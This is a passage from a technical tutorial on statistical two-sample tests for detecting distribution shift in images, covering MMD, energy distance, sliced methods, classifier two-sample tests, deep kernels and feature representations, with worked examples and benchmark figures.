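Pearson's chi-squared test is the usual choice when the variable is a category, such as the class a classifier predicts. Suppose the junction classifier labels 100 reference images and 100 window images as follows.

| | Car | Truck | Bicycle | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Window | 40 | 12 | 8 | 40 |
| Expected in each | 45 | 16 | 9 | 30 |

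The samples are the same size, so if nothing has changed, each should contain about half of every class total. The statistic adds up the squared deviations from these expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

$$X^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}} = 2\left(\frac{25}{45} + \frac{16}{16} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{100}{30}\right) = 10.0.$$

Rabanser and colleagues compare this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with $C - 1$ degrees of freedom, where $C$ is the number of classes. For four classes the critical value is 7.8 and the p-value here is 0.019, so the test indicates a shift. Most of the statistic comes from the extra "empty road" predictions, which could result from fog hiding vehicles or from lighter traffic.

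The chi-squared approximation is reliable only with enough images per class, and a common rule is to require an expected count of at least five in every cell. With 100 images and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, most cells are empty, so a permutation p-value is safer.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables of an image together. It starts from a *kernel*, a function $k(x, y)$ that measures how similar two images are. The usual one is the Gaussian kernel,

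$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The *width* $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

A kernel turns a whole distribution into a function. For any image $t$, let $\mu_p(t)$ be the average similarity between $t$ and images drawn from $p$. This function is the *mean embedding* of $p$. It is high where images from $p$ are common and low where they are rare. MMD is the distance between the mean embeddings of the two distributions, in a space of functions that the kernel defines. Gretton and colleagues show that its square reduces to average similarities:

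$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x, x'$ are independent images from $p$ and $y, y'$ from $q$. If the distributions agree, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel the converse also holds, so any difference between $p$ and $q$ makes the true MMD positive. This isn't so for every kernel. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for instance, gives zero whenever the means and variances (and, for several variables, the covariances) agree.

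From samples of $m$ and $n$ images, the unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first two sums leave out each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would push the estimate up. As a result, the estimate can be slightly negative.

In the exposure example with $\sigma = 3$, two of the six pairs of reference scores are identical and four differ by 1, so their average similarity is 0.964. In the window, two pairs are identical and four differ by 7, so the average is 0.377. The sixteen pairs with one score from each sample differ by 3 or 4, and their average is 0.509. The estimate is $0.964 + 0.377 - 2 \times 0.509 \approx 0.32$. To get a p-value, the test computes all similarities once, then shuffles the labels "reference" and "window" repeatedly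 and recomputes the estimate from the same similarities each time.

### How the kernel width can hide a shift

The result depends on the width. The table repeats the exposure example with four widths, using all 70 splits.

| Width $\sigma$ | Estimated MMD² | Splits at least this extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 6 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 1.060 | 2 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.323 | 4 | 0.057 |
| 100 | −0.0004 | 54 | 0.771 |

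At a width of 0.1, only identical scores count as similar. Scores of 4 and 5 have a similarity of about $10^{-22}$, which is lost to rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the observed split has the same statistic as every other split that keeps equal scores together. At a width of 100, all scores look almost the same, and the statistic essentially compares the two means. The means are equal here, so the statistic doesn't detect the shift. A larger estimate also doesn't mean a better width, since the estimate is larger at 0.1 than at 3 but the evidence is weaker.

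Gretton and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance between all pairs in the pooled sample, as a compromise between the two extremes, and call this a heuristic. In the example, the median is 3. With that width, the test just misses significance at the 0.05 level, but with a width of 1 it is significant. Computing the median from the pooled images doesn't invalidate a permutation test, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the median.

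The median rule can be far too coarse for a faint corruption. If pixel values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.25, two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart ($\sqrt{2 \times 3072 \times 0.25^2} \approx 19.6$). Gaussian noise at severity 1 moves an image by only about 2.2. The median then reflects differences in content between photographs, so the noise barely changes any similarity.

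Implementations of the rule also differ. Rabanser and colleagues' formula divides the squared distance by $\sigma$ instead of $2\sigma^2$, with $\sigma$ again the median distance. Under this formula as written, two CIFAR-10 images 20 apart would have a similarity of $e^{-20}$, practically zero, compared with 0.61 under the Gaussian kernel above. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) uses a separate median for each variable, with a floor of 0.0001. Without the floor, a pixel in an image's black border would have a kernel width of zero.

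The operator can try several widths instead of choosing one. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) summarises one such method, *MMDAgg*, which reports a shift if the test at any width does. A Bonferroni correction would also work, testing each of five widths at 1%, but MMDAgg uses resampling to find less strict cut-offs. One set of resampled statistics shows how large the MMD at each width gets by chance. A second set shows how often the MMD exceeds its cut-off at one or more widths, and the method adjusts the common level until this happens about 5% of the time. Neighbouring widths tend to give false alarms on the same shuffles, so each width is tested at a level between 1% and 5%. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* ran MMDAgg for comparison, with 1,999 resamples in each set and 50 adjustment steps.

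*MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) also adapts over a set of kernels without setting images aside to choose among them. Another option is to learn the kernel with a neural network.

### The quadratic cost and ways around it

MMD needs the similarity of every pair of images. Comparing 1,000 images with another 1,000 involves about two million pairs, which is easy to compute. Comparing 10,000 with another 10,000 involves 200 million, and the full table of similarities takes up 3.2 gigabytes. Rabanser and colleagues limited their kernel tests to 1,000 window images for this reason.

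Gretton and colleagues propose a version whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of images. It takes two reference images and two window images at a time, computes

$$h = k(x_1,x_2) + k(y_1,y_2) - k(x_1,y_2) - k(x_2,y_1),$$

and averages $h$ over separate groups of four. With 1,000 images per sample there are 500 groups and 2,000 similarities instead of two million. The average is close to normally distributed, so it needs no shuffling either. The drawback is a much noisier estimate. The method makes sense when images are plentiful and computing time is short, and a camera that produces thousands of frames an hour may fit that description. A hospital that takes 40 scans a day does not.

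Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, reduce the computation by working in batches. They split the training, reference and window images into $n$ batches of $k$ images each. For each batch number, they compute the distances from the training batch to the reference batch and to the window batch, then apply a paired t-test to the differences between the two distances. With 5,000 images per set, 50 batches of 100 require one fiftieth of the similarities that a full comparison does. On simulated data, batching had more power than the full permutation test when both used the same amount of computation. This is weak evidence about images, and the full test remains preferable when the operator has enough computing power to run it.

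*Random Fourier features* approximate the kernel. The method draws $D$ random vectors $w$, with entries from a normal distribution of standard deviation $1/\sigma$, and random offsets $b$ between 0 and $2\pi$. It describes each image by $D$ numbers of the form $\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(w \cdot x + b)$. The dot product of two such descriptions is approximately $k(x,y)$, so the squared distance between the average descriptions of the reference and the window approximates MMD². Pullu and colleagues used 200 features on a table of 137.5 million rows with known changes injected, and set the threshold on unchanged data. When the changes were strong, the method flagged 80.4% of the affected segments and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. It could not reliably detect the weakest changes.

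### Energy distance

The energy distance uses plain distances and has no width to choose:

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert y-y'\rVert.$$

Replacing the similarity $k(x,y)$ in the MMD formula with the negative of the distance between $x$ and $y$ gives the energy distance. If the distributions are the same, images from different samples are on average as far apart as images from the same sample, so the energy distance is zero. Any difference between the distributions makes it positive, provided the average distances are finite.

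In the exposure example, the average distance is 3.5 between scores from different samples, 0.67 between reference scores, and 4.67 between window scores. The energy distance is $7 - 0.67 - 4.67 \approx 1.67$, and 14 of the 70 splits give a value at least as large, so the p-value is 0.20. This is weaker evidence of a shift than MMD gives at widths of 1 or 3. Large distances dominate the averages, so the energy distance detects broad displacements better than changes in fine structure. It takes as much computation as MMD because both use every pair.

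The permutation p-value changes if only one variable is multiplied by ten, but not if all of them are, so variables with different units need rescaling before the test.

### Wasserstein distance along random directions

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance the points of one sample must move to turn it into the other. For a single variable, it equals the area between the two cumulative curves, whose largest gap is the KS statistic. When the samples are the same size, one can compute it by sorting both, pairing their values in order, and averaging the absolute differences. In the exposure example, the pairs are (4, 1), (4, 1), (5, 8) and (5, 8), so the distance is 3. The permutation p-value is 0.20, the same as for the energy distance.

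Images with many variables have no such order, and finding the best pairing takes time that grows with the cube of the sample size. The *sliced* Wasserstein distance avoids this by reducing each image to one number. It draws a random direction $s$, a vector of length 1 with one entry per variable, and computes the projection $s \cdot x$ for every image $x$. It then applies the sorting method to the projections and averages the result over many directions.

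Suppose each image has two pixels, each either $-1$ or $1$. The two pixels are always equal in the reference images and always different in the window images. Each pixel is $-1$ half the time in both samples, so separate KS tests detect no difference. But along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the reference images project to $\pm 1.41$ and the window images to 0, a distance of 1.41. The distance is 0 along either axis and averages about 0.75 over all directions.

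Pullu and colleagues averaged the distance over 100 random directions and reported a change whenever the average exceeded 0.05. This fixed threshold gave false alarms in about 10% of cases. A distance has no natural cut-off, so a permutation p-value is better when there is time to compute it.

### The sliced rank statistic

Stein and de Frutos (2026), in *Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics*, also project images onto random directions but then use only the order of the projections. They draw $K$ reference scores at random, add one window score, and count how many of the reference scores lie at or below it. If nothing has changed, all $K+1$ scores come from the same distribution, so the count is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to $K$. If the window has changed, some counts usually become more common than others.

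Nobody has to do the drawing, because the probabilities have a formula. For one direction, the calculation goes as follows.

1. For each window image, find $u$, the share of reference projections at or below its own projection.
2. Compute the probability of each count $r$, which is $\binom{K}{r} u^r (1-u)^{K-r}$. With $K = 2$ and $u = 0.75$, the counts 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 6%, 38% and 56%.
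3. Average these probabilities over all window images to get a histogram $Q(0), \dots, Q(K)$.
4. Measure how far the histogram is from flat:

$$T_K = (K+1)\sum_{r=0}^{K}\left(Q(r) - \frac{1}{K+1}\right)^2.$$

The final statistic is the average of $T_K$ over the random directions, and a permutation test turns it into a p-value.

In the exposure example, the window scores 1, 1, 8, 8 have $u = 0, 0, 1, 1$. With $K = 2$, the histogram is $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$ against a flat $(0.33, 0.33, 0.33)$, and $T_2 = 0.5$. With $K = 1$, the histogram is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is flat, so the statistic is zero. A small $K$ misses changes that a larger one would detect, because the histogram depends only on the averages of $u, u^2, \dots, u^K$. A large $K$ gives a finer but noisier histogram. Stein and de Frutos used $K = 4$ and 64 directions in their tests on synthetic data, where the false alarm rate stayed close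 to the intended 5%.

The statistic also depends on which sample serves as the reference. Swapping the two samples in the example makes every $u$ equal to 0.5 and lowers $T_2$ from 0.5 to 0.125. A swap does not change KS, MMD or the energy distance.

The test's main advantage is speed. For two sets of 1,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each, projecting onto 64 directions takes about 0.4 billion multiplications, while computing all the pairwise distances in MMD takes about 6 billion. The gap widens with sample size. Stein and de Frutos also applied the test to raw pixels from CIFAR-10-C, where it ran much faster than a test that trains a classifier.

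### Changes that each test can miss

Suppose a memory fault joins the top half of one frame to the bottom half of another. Each half comes from a genuine frame, so every pixel keeps the same distribution, and KS tests on separate pixels can't detect the fault no matter how many images they use. MMD, the energy distance and the sliced methods can detect it because they compare whole images, although they might need many images to do so.

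A single dead pixel, by contrast, produces a gap close to 1 in the KS test on that pixel, far above the critical value of 0.34. It has little effect on MMD, because it changes the squared distance between two images by less than 0.1%. It also has little effect on a projection onto a random direction, which spreads its weight over 3,072 values and gives each one a weight of about 1/55.

| Test | A change it can miss |
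|---|---|
| KS on each variable | A change only in how variables depend on each other |
| Chi-squared on predicted classes | Blur that lowers the classifier's confidence but leaves the share of each predicted class the same |
| MMD with one width | A change much finer or much coarser than the width |
| Energy distance | A change in fine detail among images that differ widely in content |
| Sliced Wasserstein | A change confined to a few variables or directions |
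| Sliced rank statistic | The same, and any change that leaves the histogram flat at the chosen $K$ |

Even tests that compare whole images detect some changes in dependence more easily than others. In the four-variable simulations of Stein and de Frutos, the sliced rank statistic had high power against one type of change and less against another. An operator who knows which faults are likely can choose a test to suit them, such as KS for dead pixels or MMD at several widths for noise of unknown strength. Running two tests is reasonable if each gets half of the permitted false alarm rate.

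No two-sample test can reliably detect every difference between distributions at a fixed sample size. Gretton and colleagues prove this with a construction that also applies to a camera. Suppose a fault makes the system replay random frames from an archive of 10,000 genuine ones, and the operator tests 100 of them. There is about a 61% chance that no frame appears twice. In that case, the 100 frames are an ordinary sample from the old distribution, so no statistic can tell them apart from live images, even though the camera has stopped working.

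## How can a trained network serve as the test?

The tests described so far compare images using a formula chosen before the window images were seen, and each formula misses some changes. An alternative is to train a network, called a *domain classifier*, to tell reference images from window images. If it succeeds on images kept out of its training, the two sets differ. The domain classifier is separate from the deployed classifier, which labels cars and trucks.

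### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the *classifier two-sample test* (C2ST) in five steps.

1. Take equal numbers of reference and window images, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
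5. Compare that accuracy with chance.

If nothing has changed, the images contain no information about the labels, and each held-out prediction is correct with probability 1/2. The number of correct predictions then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With 150 held-out images, the probability of 86 or more correct predictions is 4.3%, and the probability of 85 or more is 6.0%. At the 0.05 level, the test therefore signals a shift when at least 86 predictions (57.3%) are correct.

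Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the power. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$ and there are $n$ held-out images,

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - 1.645/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution and 1.645 is its cut-off for a one-sided 5% level. A power of 80% requires the fraction to equal 0.84. For a true accuracy of 60%, $\epsilon = 0.1$, so $\sqrt{n} = (0.822 + 0.84 \times 0.49)/0.1 \approx 12.3$ and $n$ is about 150.

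| True accuracy | Held-out images for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 52% | 3,860 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 70% | 37 |

These numbers include both reference and window images. If half of the data goes to training, the 60% row requires about 150 reference images and 150 window images in total.

### Why the data must be split, and what that costs

A classifier can memorise its training images. The simplest example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, gives each image the label of the most similar training image. Each training image is most similar to itself, so accuracy on the training images is 100% whether or not anything has changed. With 100 training images, the binomial p-value would be about $10^{-30}$ even if the camera had not changed. Large neural networks can memorise in much the same way.

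A permutation test without a split is valid if it retrains the classifier after every shuffle, but this could mean training hundreds of networks. The test also can't detect a shift if the classifier memorises every shuffled version of the data, because the training accuracy is then always 100% and the p-value is always 1. Shuffling takes little compute after a split. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) point out in *AutoML Two-Sample Test* that one can run the trained classifier once on each held-out image and shuffle the resulting scores.

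The split has to keep related images together. If two of a patient's four mammograms are in the training set and two are in the held-out set, the classifier can beat chance by recognising the patient.

Splitting the data greatly reduces the test's power when the window is small. Suppose a hospital compares one day's 40 scans with 40 reference scans and holds out half of the 80. To detect a shift, the classifier must label at least 26 of the 40 held-out scans correctly, or 65%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% does so only 32% of the time. If the hospital had the same classifier in advance and could test it on all 80 scans, the power would be 55%. The true power after splitting is probably below 32%, because 20 scans of each kind are very few to train on.

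Training on more images makes the classifier more accurate but leaves fewer for the test. Kübler and colleagues recommend an even split, though they note that it generally isn't optimal. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for large samples, the best training set size grows roughly as the total number of images to the power 3/4. With 16 times as many images, the training set would be about eight times as large, so a smaller share would go to training. One could also train a classifier on each half and test it on the other. This uses every image for both training and testing, but the two results depend on each other, and Kübler and colleagues note that reliable p-values would require a new method.

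### Scores instead of accuracy

Accuracy depends only on whether each score is above or below 0.5. Suppose a classifier gives four held-out reference images probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35 of coming from the window, and gives four window images 0.40, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48. It assigns all eight to the reference, so its accuracy is 50%. Yet every window image scores higher than every reference image. Of the 70 ways to split the eight scores into two groups of four, only this one makes the window mean exceed the reference mean by this much, so a permutation test on the scores gives a p-value of $1/70 \approx 0.014$.

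Testing accuracy discards information even with the best threshold. Suppose brightness follows a bell curve and a fault raises it by half a standard deviation. The best possible classifier is then 60% accurate, so the accuracy test needs about 150 held-out images for 80% power. A test that compares mean brightness needs about 100.

With equal sample sizes, an ideal classifier gives image $x$ the probability $f(x) = q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$ of coming from the window. The odds are therefore

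$$\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

which is the likelihood ratio of the two distributions. If both distributions were known, the most powerful test would use this ratio. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) therefore describes a test on the classifier's probabilities as an approximation to the likelihood ratio test. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, use the estimated ratio differently. They average its logarithm over the held-out window images, which estimates a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and obtain a p-value by shuffling.

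Using a classifier's accuracy as the test statistic can lose power, and researchers have worked out how much for simple cases. Ramdas (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, studied a linear classifier on two bell-shaped distributions with different means. The accuracy test's power improves at the best possible rate, but may be worse by a constant factor. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) found that, for large samples, the accuracy test needs at least 6.3 times as much data as Hotelling's $T^2$, a classical test for a difference in means. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) found that a test on the linear classifier's estimated probabilities has about the same power as $T^2$. The factor of 6.3 may not apply to neural networks and photographs.

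Accuracy is also a coarse statistic. With 20 held-out images, the probability of getting at least 15 correct under the null hypothesis is 2.1%, and the probability of getting at least 14 correct is 5.8%. A test at the 0.05 level must therefore require at least 15, which lowers its actual false alarm rate to 2.1% and reduces its power.

Kübler and colleagues measured how much detection power is lost by using a classifier's yes-or-no decisions instead of its probabilities. They tested the same classifiers both ways on simulated shifts of MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 500 images per sample before splitting, the tests using probabilities detected 61% of the shifts and those using decisions detected 51%. With 10,000 images, the rates were 87% and 86%. Using the probabilities takes no extra training, so there is little reason to base the test on accuracy alone.

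### Conformal C2ST

*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2026) uses only the order of the scores. For each held-out window image, it computes roughly the share of reference images that the classifier rates as more window-like. This is a single-image p-value with the classifier's score in place of brightness. These p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, and tend to be small if the window has changed and the classifier ranks images better than chance.

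There are two ways to combine them:

- The *uniform test* draws a fresh set of $m$ reference images for each window image, which keeps the p-values independent, and uses a KS test to check whether they are evenly spread. Its false alarm guarantee holds at any sample size and for any classifier, however bad. But with 500 window images and $m = 20$, it needs 10,000 reference images.
- The *multiple test* uses one reference set for all window images and checks whether the average p-value is below 1/2. Its guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples.

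The average p-value in the multiple test estimates the probability that the classifier scores a random reference image as more window-like than a random window image. The test is therefore close to applying the Mann–Whitney test, a much older rank test, to the classifier's scores.

Ranks help when a classifier orders images well but has its threshold in the wrong place. In the example with a brightness shift of half a standard deviation, setting the threshold one standard deviation too high lowers the accuracy from 60% to 56%. The accuracy test then needs about 420 held-out images instead of 150, according to the power formula, but the ranks don't change. Bansal and colleagues show the same effect with two variables, only one of which shifts. They also rotate the classifier's boundary, which changes the order of the scores. When the classifier uses only the variable that has not shifted,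 the power of the conformal test falls to 5%, its false alarm rate.

For their image experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,024 clean and 1,024 corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A network already trained on ImageNet converted each image into 2,048 features, and only a small network on top of these was trained for the test. They used three corruptions:

| Corruption | Strengths tested | What this means |
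|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation of 0.36 to 0.39 pixels | Each pixel keeps about 92% to 87% of its own value |
| Swirl | 0.25 to 0.50 | The image twists around its centre |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.008, with pixels from −1 to 1 | About 0.1 to 1 brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit image |

These corruptions are very mild. The blur is slightly weaker than defocus blur at severity 1 in CIFAR-10-C, and even the strongest noise has a tenth of the standard deviation of that benchmark's severity 1 noise. Saving the images in an ordinary 8-bit format would round away almost all of the weakest noise, so detecting it in images held in a computer's memory is weak evidence that it could be detected in images from a camera.

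Both conformal tests had higher power than the standard C2ST for all three corruptions. They kept this advantage when Bansal and colleagues weakened the classifier by replacing its parameters with a mixture of 5% trained and 95% random values. Part of the uniform test's advantage may come from its 20-fold supply of reference images, but the multiple test used no more images than the C2ST. The image experiment shows that ranks are better than accuracy. It did not include a fixed test such as MMD, so it does not show that a trained classifier is needed.

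Bansal and colleagues report exact figures for weakened classifiers on a different task, distinguishing correct from biased computer reconstructions of small galaxy images. The table gives the power in percent, from 50 repetitions.

| Random share of parameters | C2ST | Multiple test | Uniform test, $m = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| 80% | 40 | 74 | 86 |
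| 90% | 14 | 30 | 16 |
| 95% | 6 | 16 | 2 |

Ranks thus compensate for a moderately bad classifier, but not for an almost random one. Bansal and colleagues suggest the multiple test for very weak classifiers. This test also needs fewer reference images, so it seems the better default for most cameras.

### Deep-kernel MMD

A network can also improve MMD, which barely responds to faint noise when its Gaussian kernel compares raw pixels. Liu and colleagues train a network $\phi$ that converts images into features, and combine a Gaussian kernel $\kappa$ on the features with a Gaussian kernel $g$ on the pixels:

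$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y)) + \epsilon\big]\; g(x,y).$$

The constant $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the true MMD positive whenever the distributions differ, even if training produces useless features.

Training maximises the ratio

$$J = \frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies from sample to sample when the distributions differ. For large samples, the kernel with the largest ratio gives the most powerful test. Maximising MMD² alone would not work, since multiplying the kernel by ten makes MMD² ten times as large without making the test any better. It also makes $\sigma$ ten times as large, so the ratio stays the same.

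A kernel chosen to separate two particular samples will exaggerate the difference between them, so this method needs held-out data too. Liu and colleagues train the kernel on one part of the images, freeze it, and run an ordinary MMD permutation test on the rest.

"Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests" shows that the classifier two-sample test (C2ST) is a special case of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If the kernel checks only whether the classifier assigns both images to one chosen sample, MMD equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 1/2. A deep kernel keeps more information because training fixes only the features, and the two samples are then compared on held-out images.

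In 2020, the deep kernel outperformed its competitors on images. Liu and colleagues compared real MNIST digits with digits from a generative network, and CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs meant to match it. The table shows the share of tests that reported a difference.

| Test | MNIST, 200 images per sample | MNIST, 400 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-kernel MMD | 56% | 99.6% | 74% |
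| C2ST on mean scores | 23% | 71% | 53% |
| C2ST on accuracy | 19% | 65% | 45% |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel with trained width | 19% | 36% | 32% |

To compare CIFAR-10.1 with CIFAR-10, training used 1,000 images from each dataset and the test used another 1,031 from each. The CIFAR-10.1 team had earlier tried a domain classifier and found no significant difference.

Much of the improvement on MNIST came from the training objective. When Liu and colleagues kept the mean-score statistic but trained the network to maximise the signal-to-noise ratio, the test's power with 400 images rose from 71% to 94%. Kübler and colleagues later proved that the function with the smallest squared error has the largest signal-to-noise ratio for a test on mean scores, and that ordinary classifier training has the same ideal solution when the samples are the same size. The two results are compatible because a network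 trained on a few hundred images can be far from the ideal function.

### Learned tests against fixed ones

Kübler and colleagues compared three tests on the benchmark of Rabanser and colleagues, which applies noise, rotations, missing classes and other changes to MNIST and CIFAR-10. The first, MMDAgg, combines several fixed kernels and doesn't split the data. The second is the deep kernel test, with the settings Liu and colleagues used. The third, their own, uses automated machine learning (AutoML) to select and train a model on the pixels, then compares the model's mean scores. The table gives the share of shifts each test detected, with sample sizes counted before any split.

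| Images per sample | MMDAgg | Deep-kernel MMD | AutoML scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 19% | 24% |
| 50 | 40% | 25% | 37% |
| 200 | 46% | 40% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 56% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 65% | 87% |

Each figure comes from 330 runs, so differences of three or four points could be due to chance. With 20 or 50 images, the learned tests did no better than the fixed kernels. Rabanser and colleagues had also found their domain classifier weak with 100 images or fewer. From about 1,000 images, the AutoML test was clearly better than the fixed kernels. The deep kernel had led in 2020 but did not lead on these shifts.

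Learned tests also take longer. Kübler and colleagues allowed five minutes of training per test on ordinary processors. At that rate, testing 100 cameras every hour would take 200 hours of computing a day. A KS test on a few features takes well under a second. After training, though, a test on scores scales better than MMD because each shuffle handles $n$ scores instead of about $n^2$ similarities. Continuous monitors can avoid a fixed split between training and test images by testing each new image before training on it.

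Another difficulty is that a network will use whatever difference is easiest to find. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared real and generated photographs pixel by pixel, their tests separated the two almost perfectly, no matter how realistic the generated images looked, because those images contained a faint checkerboard pattern. A camera's domain classifier would likewise separate images by a clock printed in the corner of the frame.

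An operator who expects a particular fault can avoid both the split and the repeated training. For example, they could blur old images from the same camera and train a classifier in advance to tell blurred images from clean ones. Because the classifier wasn't trained on the current window or reference sample, all of those images can be used in the test, and a permutation test on its scores is valid. However, this classifier may miss faults that don't resemble blur.

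### Finding the images that changed most

A domain classifier gives every image a score, so it can also help explain an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues sort the images by how confidently the classifier assigns them to the window and show the top ones to a person. If these all have a pale patch in the same corner, the lens probably needs cleaning. MMD and KS tests on whole samples don't produce such a ranking directly.

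The other end of the ranking, where the network most confidently assigns images to the reference, is useful when something has disappeared. If trucks no longer use the road, no image in the window looks unusual, but the images at this end will tend to contain trucks.

Rabanser and colleagues found an unexpected shift this way. Their tests detected a difference between the original training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be random samples of the same digits. Many of the top-ranked images were sixes, and the average six in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than the average six in the test set. A KS test on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, against a Bonferroni threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. They chose to test the sixes after looking at the data, which makes the p-value too low, but the result would still be significant if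 the threshold were divided by ten to allow for all ten digits.

The ranking is worth inspecting only after the test has reported a shift. A classifier that performs no better than chance still puts some images at the top, and a person looking at twenty of them may well see a pattern that isn't there.

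## Which features of an image should be tested?

Operators rarely run a two-sample test on raw pixels. Photographs differ mainly because their scenes differ, and this variation hides most changes in image quality. Testing each pixel separately also requires a strict Bonferroni correction. Most monitors therefore convert each image into a shorter list of numbers, its *representation*, and run the test on that.

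Testing features from a trained network instead of raw pixels can make a difference between sets of images much easier to detect. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, used MMD to compare six images of handwritten fours with six of handwritten nines at the 0.01 significance level. The test found a difference in 8% of trials with raw pixels and in 99% with 84 features from a small network that reads digits. The network had learned from labelled fours and nines, so its features suit this comparison unusually well. They may be much less useful when the camera, not the digit, has changed.

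### How a representation can erase a shift

Suppose a sensor fault adds 0.1 to every odd column of pixels and subtracts 0.1 from every even column, and the monitor first halves each image's width by averaging pairs of neighbouring columns. A row with the values 0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 becomes 0.4, 0.2, 0.7, 0.5, but the averages are still 0.3 and 0.6. The fault therefore changes the distribution of pixels but not the distribution of the features being tested. A person would see the stripes at once, but the test flags them no more often than it raises false alarms on clean images, no matter how many images it receives.

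A weakness of any representation made of 32 weighted sums of 3,072 pixel values is that an image can change in at least 3,040 independent directions without changing the sums.

However, *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any continuous representation that isn't constant, an arbitrarily small change to a completely hidden shift can make it show in the features. In the striped images, for example, white pixels can't get any brighter, so the stripes slightly lower the averages in very bright areas. But the theorem sets no minimum size for the difference in the features, and a test might need millions of images to detect it. The important measure in practice is how far a corruption moves the features compared with their ordinary variation.

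### Principal components, random projections and autoencoders

*Principal components analysis* finds the directions in which a set of images varies most and describes each image by its position along them. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 components, which account for about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10. Photographs vary most in their coarse patterns of light and dark, so a test on the leading components should detect fog and changes in brightness or contrast but miss noise and mild blur.

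The table shows how much Gaussian noise adds to the variance along one direction, assuming no clipping and pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives a total variance of 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192.

| Direction | Variance of clean images | Added by noise, severity 1 | Added by noise, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 32 leading components | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Random direction | 0.0625 | 2.6% | 16% |
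| Average of the 3,040 other components | 0.0126 | 13% | 79% |

The noise is most visible in the components that the method discards. An operator can recover this information by also testing the reconstruction error, the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction from the 32 components. Noise raises this error and blur lowers it. The components must be fitted to a separate set of images, because components fitted to the reference sample reconstruct that sample better than new images, and the test would detect this difference even without a shift.

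A *random projection* computes weighted sums of an image's colour values, using random weights. It is not tuned to any kind of corruption, so it should respond moderately to both noise and brightness. It is a poor choice for local faults. In the common sparse version, most weights are zero, so each projection of a CIFAR-10 image uses only about 55 of its 3,072 colour values. With 32 projections, there is a 56% chance that a given value appears in none of them.

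An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, which rewards getting the coarse layout right. A linear autoencoder keeps the same information as principal components, so a trained autoencoder will probably also hide fine noise. Training may not help, since an untrained encoder with random weights did best among the representations that Rabanser and colleagues combined with MMD.

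### The deployed classifier's outputs

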